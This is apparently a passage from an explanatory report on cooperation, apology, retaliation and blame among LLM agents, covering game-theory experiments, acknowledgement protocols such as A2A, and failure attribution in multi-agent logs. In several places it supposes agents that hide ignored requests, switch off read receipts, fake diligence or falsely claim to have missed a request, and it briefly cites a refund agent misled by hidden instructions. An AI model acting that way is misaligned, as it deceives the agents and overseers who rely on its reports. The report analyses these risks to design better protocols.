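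With equal starting numbers and the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for three of the models and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When 10% of moves flipped at random, these figures rose to between 14% and 31%. Noise helped aggressive strategies with every model and every style of prompt. But the experiment doesn't measure how often the models retaliate, and a program written in advance can't assess whether a particular defection was an accident.

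### Apologies after an imposed outcome

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what models say after a bad outcome and what they do next. Between August and October 2026, they tested GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairing each model with a copy of itself.

The researchers told the agents how a first round had ended, rather than having them play it. Either both agents had cooperated, both had defected, or one had exploited the other. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and picked a reason from a list. The agents then saw each other's decisions and chose whether to cooperate in one more round.

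In the conventional version of the game, each agent lost 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it lost nothing and its partner lost 10. A mild version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and a harsh version also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5. The study produced 8,640 game records. In 480 of them, agents knew only the latest outcome. In 7,680, they also read about an earlier round and who had apologised after it. In the other 480, they could offer compensation.

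GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated, while Mistral Large 3 often apologised after its partner had exploited it. The table covers apologies without compensation. The first column of figures compares how often each model apologised after exploiting its partner and after being exploited, when it knew about an earlier round. The other two columns show what happened after a model exploited its partner and apologised.

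| Model | Extra apologies when at fault (percentage points) | Apologiser then cooperated | Exploited partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was a good sign that the model would cooperate, but its partner often didn't forgive it. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time after exploiting its partner and apologising, compared with 41% when it didn't apologise. An apology from Mistral Large 3 could be a bad sign. After mutual defection, the model cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. In all 30 trials where agents knew only the latest outcome and Mistral Large 3 had been exploited, both it and its partner apologised, then both defected in the next round.

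How often Claude Opus 4.8 apologised also varied with earlier apologies. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% if it alone had. The agents chose for themselves whether to apologise, so none of these comparisons shows that an apology caused cooperation.

### Why an apology is not a confession

Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, even though neither agent had done anything wrong. It did so only in the harsh version, where mutual cooperation gave the pair a total penalty of 10, the same as when one agent exploited the other. It may have been expressing regret about the disappointing result.

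Claude may also have misread the game. The prompts called the choices Option A and Option B, and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. In the experiment with compensation, it apologised after mutual cooperation in 10 of 30 trials, and both agents defected afterwards in all 10. An agent at work is less likely to mix up its options when they are concrete, such as whether to run the tests.

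An apology is evidence of guilt only if guilty agents apologise more often than innocent ones. Suppose an agent asks a colleague for help, gets no reply, and thinks there is a 16% chance that the colleague refused. If the colleague would apologise equally often after refusing and after missing the request, an apology leaves that chance at 16%. If it were 20 times as likely to apologise after refusing, an apology would raise the chance to about 79%. GPT-5.5 apologised at least 20 times as often after exploiting others as after being exploited, but Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't test missed requests.

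A colleague that missed a request may believe that both agents cooperated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely apologised after mutual cooperation, so a colleague running on either model would probably say nothing unless the asker raised the matter. The asker shouldn't treat the missing apology as a second offence or as proof of innocence. An agent that ignored a request can hide that it did so, whereas agents in the study couldn't hide a defection.

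If the asker complains, a colleague that never saw the request could truthfully say that it has no record of one, is sorry the asker got no help, and can run the tests now. It couldn't truthfully say that it had decided not to help, and it should avoid claiming that the request was lost in transit, since the request may have reached its queue and gone unread.

### What compensation changed

In the experiment with compensation, an agent that apologised could take on some of its partner's penalty. No model did this when it had cooperated. The table shows the results for cases where the model had exploited its partner, with 30 trials per model.

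| Model | Trials with compensation | Average amount | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 21% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 3% | no trials |

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro look like a clear case of a costly signal, which is convincing because an insincere agent wouldn't pay for it. After an apology alone, the apologiser always cooperated, but its partner defected in 18 of 22 trials. After compensation, the partner cooperated in all eight trials. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the reverse pattern. Mistral Large 3 paid compensation every time, but its partner almost never cooperated in return. It was also the only model to pay after mutual defection, and both agents then cooperated in 8 of 30 trials.

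Since the agents chose when to pay and how much, something other than the compensation may explain the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment also ended after the next choice, so neither agent had a longer relationship to protect. Researchers could test whether compensation works by assigning the amounts at random.

The same experiment measured how often fairly recent models retaliate. Among agents that a partner had exploited, 2 of 60 defected in the next round with GPT-5.5, 28 with Claude Opus 4.8, 39 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59 with Mistral Large 3. Whether an asker retaliates against a silent colleague could therefore depend more on the model the asker runs on than on any apology the colleague makes.

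### Punishment in a public-goods game

Agents can also punish each other directly instead of withholding cooperation. Teo tested this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (working draft, June 2026), using Qwen 2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights. Groups of four agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. All four agents then received 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off.

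In some groups, agents could then punish each other, giving up 1 token to take 3 from another agent. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. The models contributed less when they could punish.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and later dealt |
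|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models gave more punishment to agents that contributed more, which is likely to discourage contributions. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors. Teo warns that this pattern varied with the wording of the prompt, and that the software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

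The last column shows that agents punished in one round were hardly any more likely to punish in the next. This offers only limited reassurance about retaliation spirals, because the game gave agents little chance to retaliate. Punishers were anonymous, and the punishment prompt listed each member's contribution but not any earlier punishment.

An agent that withholds help can't be anonymous in the same way, because its partner knows whom it asked. When agents in the apology study knew who had exploited them, many retaliated, and two copies of a trained pricing model can take turns cutting prices in response to each other. Teo's results are better evidence of a different danger, that a model may punish the wrong agent without provocation.

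### Steering forgiveness inside a model

An engineer could prompt an agent to be more forgiving. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, instead changed Qwen 2.5-7B's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

They first had the model answer 50 questions under instructions that encouraged forgiveness and under others that encouraged holding people to account. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs that differed clearly. They subtracted the average activations for unforgiving answers from those for forgiving ones, at layer 20 of the model's 28 layers. The result is a direction in the model's activations, x, that should correspond to forgiveness. Measuring how far an answer's activations point along x gives a forgiveness score. To steer the model, they added a multiple of x while it was writing:

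new activation = old activation + βx

A positive β should make the model more forgiving, and a negative β less. They tested values from −3 to 3 in eight scenarios based on five games:

- a trust game, in which the model could send up to $100 to a partner that had previously returned nothing, with or without an apology
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma after a partner's defection
- a game in which the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a partner that had taken too much
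- a choice between a reliable and an unreliable partner
- a division of $100 between a partner that had returned half of what it received and one that had returned nothing.

Positive steering made the model's answers sound more forgiving in every game, according to GPT-4.1-mini's ratings. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, the punishment game and the choice of partner. In the trust game, a strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent only about $30, as a cautious first step. Negative steering had less predictable effects, and in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma it made the answers sound more forgiving.

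Steering can change choices substantially. When Sun and Zhang used the same method for altruism, the average amount the model gave away out of $100 rose from $15 without steering to $55 at β = 3. Steering still changed what the model said more than what it did. In a game where the model could repay a partner for a loss it had caused, its altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the amount it paid rose by half.

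Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for how forgiving the model expects others to be. It might help an agent that withholds an apology because it expects retaliation, but they tested only one small model and no continuing relationships. Anyone who steers an agent towards forgiveness should check whether it resumes helping, because its messages may improve while its behaviour gets worse.

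### When the partner's move is uncertain

In most of these experiments, the agent sees exactly what its partner did. An example prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) lists both players' actions in each earlier round. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large the full history of every game. They added errors only to the artificial games they used to train a program to recognise strategies. These designs can show how a model responds to a known defection, but not whether it would wrongly treat a missed request as a defection.

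Some 2026 experiments involve more uncertainty. Nishimoto and colleagues slowed communication between agents running on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each agent to infer its partner's personality before choosing a move. But the prompt still stated the partner's current strategy and when that strategy had last changed. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the recipient has nothing to infer because it sees whether the donor helped, while everyone else relies on gossip. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) penalises agents in a marketplace based on noisy and biased complaints, but a fixed rule rather than a language model decides the penalties.

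*Audit Without Verification* (2026) comes closer to the asker's problem. Language models had to say which agent in a chain was responsible for a missing document. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95% of cases, almost regardless of where the omission had occurred or which document was missing. Its accusations contained 0.046 bits of information about the true source, out of about 2.3 possible, compared with 0.715 bits for a Claude model. The agents could leave the source blank, but did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the cases they passed on for review. An asker with the same habit would name a culprit when it should say it doesn't know. *BLADE* avoids forcing a verdict by recording its findings as evidence about each exchange of information.

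Researchers could test blame for silence more directly by telling an agent that it got no reply and that one request in ten goes missing, then varying that rate. They could record whether the agent withholds help and ask it to assign blame. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) already asks agents to rate blame after each joint loss, on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. If an agent withheld help as often when half of all requests went missing as when 1% did, it would be treating every silence as a refusal.

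## Acknowledgements, logs and agents that avoid looking

Acknowledgements reduce how much an agent has to guess when its request for help gets no answer. A message system can return up to three. A delivery receipt confirms that the request reached the other agent's queue, a read receipt confirms that the other agent opened it, and an acceptance is that agent's own promise to do the work. Each one rules out some of the five explanations for silence in the testing case.

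| Last thing the asker received | What it rules out | What could still explain the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Any of the five explanations |
| Delivery receipt | The request got lost | The colleague didn't read it, couldn't help, left it to a third agent or refused |
| Read receipt | The colleague didn't read it | The colleague couldn't help, left it to a third agent or refused |
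| Acceptance | The colleague left it to a third agent or refused at the start | The colleague failed later or changed its mind, or its results got lost |

Suppose q = 0.9 and h = 0.95, and half of all missed requests get lost while the other half sit unread. Without a receipt, the chance that a silent colleague saw the request is 31%. A delivery receipt raises it to 47% and a read receipt to 100%. If half of the colleagues that see a request and stay silent are unable to help, the chance that silence is a refusal is 16% without a receipt, 24% with a delivery receipt and 50% with a read receipt.

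A missing read receipt is evidence too. If the colleague's software sends receipts automatically and one in ten gets lost, silence without a receipt leaves only a 4% chance that the colleague saw the request. But a colleague that can switch receipts off will do so if it plans to refuse, so a missing receipt is no longer good evidence that it didn't see the request. If the colleague is a language model, a receipt may confirm only that the request entered its prompt, and the model can still overlook it there.

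An early refusal can be nearly as useful as an acceptance. If the colleague declines at four o'clock, the asker has two hours to run the tests itself or find someone else. If an asker punishes an honest refusal as harshly as silence, its colleagues have no reason to tell it that they are declining.

An asker who expects a receipt and doesn't get one also knows to try again. Suppose requests and receipts each go missing one time in ten, and the losses are independent. Three attempts then reduce the chance that no request arrives to 0.1%. If none of the three brings a receipt, there is still an 85% chance that at least one request arrived.

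### Why acknowledgements never add up to common knowledge

No number of acknowledgements can make a request common knowledge if any message might get lost. The classic example is the coordinated-attack problem, in which two generals on opposite hills can defeat an enemy in the valley only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send.

Suppose some exchange of messages could guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must therefore attack even if the message never arrives. So the exchange would work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

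In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied a closely related problem in which only one of two players learns which situation they are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* describes a version in which the players' e-mail systems send the messages and the situation that calls for a message has a probability of 49%.

The same structure can arise between two agents, A and B, that share a database. When the database has a fault, each agent earns 5 if both switch to a backup. An agent that switches alone, or when there is no fault, loses 10, and an agent that doesn't switch earns 0. The database has a fault 49% of the time, and only A can detect it. When there is a fault, A's computer messages B's, and the two computers acknowledge every message they receive, including acknowledgements, until one gets lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being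 lost.

If B receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that there is no fault, so B stays put. Suppose A has detected a fault but received no acknowledgement. There is a 53% chance that its own message got lost, in which case B will stay put, and a 47% chance that B's reply got lost. A would therefore lose at least 2.9 on average by switching, so it stays put too.

Suppose B has received A's message and acknowledged it, but heard nothing more. There is a 53% chance that B's acknowledgement got lost, which would leave A in the position just described, so B doesn't switch either. The same reasoning applies after every further message. Both agents may know about the fault, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet neither ever switches.

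They would do better with one message and no acknowledgements. A could switch whenever it detected a fault, and B whenever it received the message. This would work nine times in ten, and A would earn an average of 3.5 per fault. *Faulty Communication* finds that the failure to coordinate also occurs with more realistic message timing and more than two players.

Assigning blame is easier than coordinating an attack because the agents don't have to act at the same moment. One read receipt shows the asker that its colleague saw the request. The colleague may not know whether the receipt arrived, but how much it is to blame depends on what it knew about the request.

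The asker could then penalise only silences that follow a read receipt. If refusing a request saves a colleague 1 and nine receipts in ten arrive, a penalty of 1.11 is enough to deter it from refusing a request it has seen. A colleague that missed the request is never penalised. The penalty is also unlikely to start a retaliation spiral, because the colleague knows it refused.

### What agent protocols record

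Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to pass each other tasks, already records some of this. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The asker gets a description of the other agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but can't see that agent's memory, tools or plans.

Google Cloud's reference page *REST Resource* defines most of these states. *Protocol Operations*, General Intelligence Systems' guide to a software library for A2A, adds a state for missing authentication and describes "rejected" as refused.

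| A2A state | Meaning | What it shows about a silent colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The task has been submitted and acknowledged | The request arrived |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | The agent has started work |
| Input or authentication required | The agent needs something more | It can't continue yet |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | Something went wrong, as in an implementation error |
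| Rejected | The agent refused the task | It declined, though perhaps because it couldn't help |

None of these states means that an agent has read a request but not yet decided what to do. If a task stays at "submitted", the agent may be ignoring it or may never have looked. "Working" means that the agent has read the request and more or less accepted it.

According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an asker can subscribe to updates until a task is completed, failed, canceled or rejected. But *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* notes that an agent can answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task, so there may be no task states to look up afterwards. Because the asker can't see the other agent's internal workings, it generally has to rely on that agent's own report that it is working.

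A2A is still much more informative than a system that reports only that it sent a message. With A2A, a colleague can refuse explicitly, and an asker can tell a lost request from one that arrived.

### Choosing not to look

Receipts create a new problem if the asker excuses every colleague that didn't see a request, because a colleague can then avoid both helping and the risk of a penalty by never opening its inbox.

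People avoid requests too. For *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston over four days. The bell ringers stayed silent and avoided eye contact in some periods, and in others greeted each passer-by and said "Please give today."

When a bell ringer stood at only one entrance, asking aloud raised the number of givers by 55% and the amount donated by 69%. Hardly anyone avoided her when she was silent, but asking aloud cut the number of times shoppers passed through that entrance by about a third, from 2,563 to 1,728.

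Most of the missing shoppers seem to have used a third door around the corner. The researchers didn't know it led into the store and so didn't count traffic there, but they inferred its use from the drop at the two main doors. The experiment also had only 16 blocks of time, so chance differences between blocks could have caused the drop. To check, the researchers later counted shoppers at the same times of day and week with no bell ringers present, and traffic through the main doors barely varied.

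Andreoni and colleagues argue that people avoided the bell ringer because they expected to give or to feel guilty, not because they were callous. A purely selfish shopper would have no reason to avoid the bell ringer, since they could walk past and give nothing. A selfish AI agent would feel no guilt, but it would have a similar reason not to look for requests if its colleagues punished refusals and excused missed requests.

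In laboratory experiments, people can avoid learning whether their choices hurt someone. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found that people were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences of their choices uncertain. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, describe the best-known version. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $5 might raise another person's payment from $1 to $5 or lower it from $5 to $1, and participants could find out which by clicking a button. In the original experiment, 44% chose without finding out.

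Grossman and Hua report that in 14 later studies, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) also stayed ignorant, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. Some of them were probably inattentive rather than evasive. The default mattered a lot in one study, where ignorance was most common when participants had to act to see the information, less common when they had to choose either way, and least common when they saw it unless they opted out. Another study in the review found that ignorance can still protect people from blame.

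These experiments involved people, and the participants knew there was something to find out, so they were more like an agent that leaves a message unopened than one whose message got lost. Still, the effect of defaults suggests that engineers could take the simple precaution of putting requests directly into an agent's prompt instead of an inbox it has to open.

### Making attention worthwhile

If agents have to choose whether to check for messages, the asker can give them a reason to do so. Suppose attention costs a per request and raises the chance of seeing it from q₀ to q₁. Suppose too that every silence costs the silent agent F, whatever the cause, and that F is greater than c, so an agent helps whenever it sees a request. Its average cost per request is

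- without attention: q₀c + (1 − q₀)F
- with attention: a + q₁c + (1 − q₁)F

The agent is better off paying attention when

(q₁ − q₀)(F − c) > a

Attention prevents some penalties, but it also leads the agent to see more requests and so help more often. With q₀ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.9, c = 1 and a = 0.4, attention is worthwhile for the agent only if F is greater than 2. If F is 1.5, the agent will help with every request it happens to see but won't make the effort to see more.

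An asker that uses generous tit-for-tat must therefore forgive less. At q = 0.9, it could forgive up to 78% of silences and still deter refusals, but it must forgive fewer than 56% to make attention worthwhile as well. Making attention easier allows more forgiveness. If a fell to 0.1, F would need to be only 1.25.

Chips can also be too weak a reward. The same formula applies, with the value of the next chip in place of F. In the earlier example with three chips each, the sixth chip was worth only 1.03, so an agent that already had five would check for messages only if checking cost it about 0.01 or less.

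Attention benefits the pair when (q₁ − q₀)(b − c) is greater than a. In this example, the extra help adds 1.6 and attention subtracts 0.4, so it does. If the penalty F equalled b, the agent would be attentive exactly when that benefited the pair. But a smaller F wastes less, unless the asker receives the penalty as compensation.

### Strict liability or reasonable care

The rule above resembles strict liability in law, because it penalizes the agent for every silence, even if the agent did everything it could. A negligence rule would excuse a missed request if the agent had taken reasonable care, which here means paying attention. A careful agent's average cost would then be a + q₁c, while a careless one's would still be q₀c + (1 − q₀)F. With the same numbers, F must exceed 1.6, instead of 2, for being careful to have the lower average cost.

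| Rule | Penalty needed for attention | Average penalty per request for a careful agent | What the asker must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse every missed request | No penalty is enough | 0 | Whether the agent saw the request |
| Penalise every silence | More than 2 | At least 0.2 | Whether it got help |
| Excuse careful agents | More than 1.6 | 0 | Whether the agent paid attention, and whether it saw the request |

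The negligence rule is fairer and needs a smaller penalty, but it depends on good records. If an asker could confirm that a colleague had checked its inbox but not what it had seen there, the colleague could check, find a request, ignore it and claim to have missed it. Its only loss would be 0.4 for attention, compared with 1.3 for an honest, careful agent. An agent could also fake care by opening its inbox on schedule without processing the contents.

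Strict liability avoids these problems because the asker needs to know only that it got no help. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the colleague, which may know better than the asker how often to check. But if the colleague compensates the asker for every unanswered request, the asker has little reason to take precautions of its own, such as sending a second message or choosing a reliable channel. The negligence rule gives it a reason to take them, because the asker bears the loss when a careful colleague misses a request.

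Colleagues on the same message system could reasonably use the negligence rule if the software automatically recorded inbox checks and read receipts. Without trustworthy records, an asker probably has to penalise silence, but should keep the penalty as small as it can.

### Can logs settle blame?

After a task fails, someone with the complete log can ask a language model which agent was responsible. The standard test of this is Who&When, a benchmark of logs from 127 multi-agent systems that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The model has to find the decisive error, the earliest step where a correct action would have made the task succeed. The best results in the paper were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and only 14.2% in identifying the exact step.

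In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace a final failure backwards through the information behind it, marking where errors enter, spread or get corrected. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. They then use a model to judge which of up to four suspected steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

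In an example from *BLADE*, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing the information alone would not show whether the program or the agent was at fault, so *BLADE* also checks how each agent used the information. It runs on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

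The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's 126 logs from automatically generated teams and 58 logs from a hand-built team. None of these methods had access to the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Model | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | GPT-4o | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
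| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Read the whole log at once | Jev | 64% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| *BLADE* | Jev | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from using a different model. On generated teams, Jev found the right step half the time just by reading the log, matching Liao and colleagues' result with GPT-4o and a much more elaborate method. The best methods in the table still blame the wrong agent in a quarter to a third of cases.

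The newest method, from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), starts from the final result and traces handoffs between agents and repeated content backwards, so the model reads only the related steps in detail. With two models on two benchmarks, it was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate at identifying the exact step than the best of ten earlier methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. On Who&When, it was given the correct answers to the tasks, and the ten methods did not include *BLADE* or the one by Liao and colleagues, so these results don't show which of the three is best.

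The decisive error is harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which this error typically came 48 steps before the end. The best existing method it tested found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. A new method found it in 24.1% and identified the responsible role in 51.1%.

Failures that researchers create on purpose can be easier to trace. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error, which gives 12,326 failed runs with known causes. On the part of this benchmark with the same hand-built team design as Who&When, *BLADE* found the right step 80.9% of the time. Its researchers first had to remove records that gave away the answer in 636 of the 811 runs.

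*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that even a perfect reader can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. The final check by Liao and colleagues has this weakness because a model only predicts the effect of the correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead changes a step and runs the rest of the task again. Its example is a customer-service agent that pays a refund after reading a message with hidden instructions. The payment follows from a decision one step earlier, though the payment itself looks like the error.

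These methods work poorly for missed requests. Liao and colleagues assume that every step in a log is something an agent did, but a colleague that never saw a request did nothing. An investigator looking for a faulty step might blame the asker for releasing the program without tests, or pick an unrelated mistake by the colleague. If the log includes reliable receipts, the asker can look up whether the request arrived and whether the colleague opened it.

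Replay could then show whether the missed request mattered. An investigator could restore the lost message, run the task again several times and see how often the colleague helped. If the colleague always ran the tests, the lost message probably caused the failure. If it always refused, the release would have failed anyway, but the colleague still wouldn't be to blame for refusing a request it never received.
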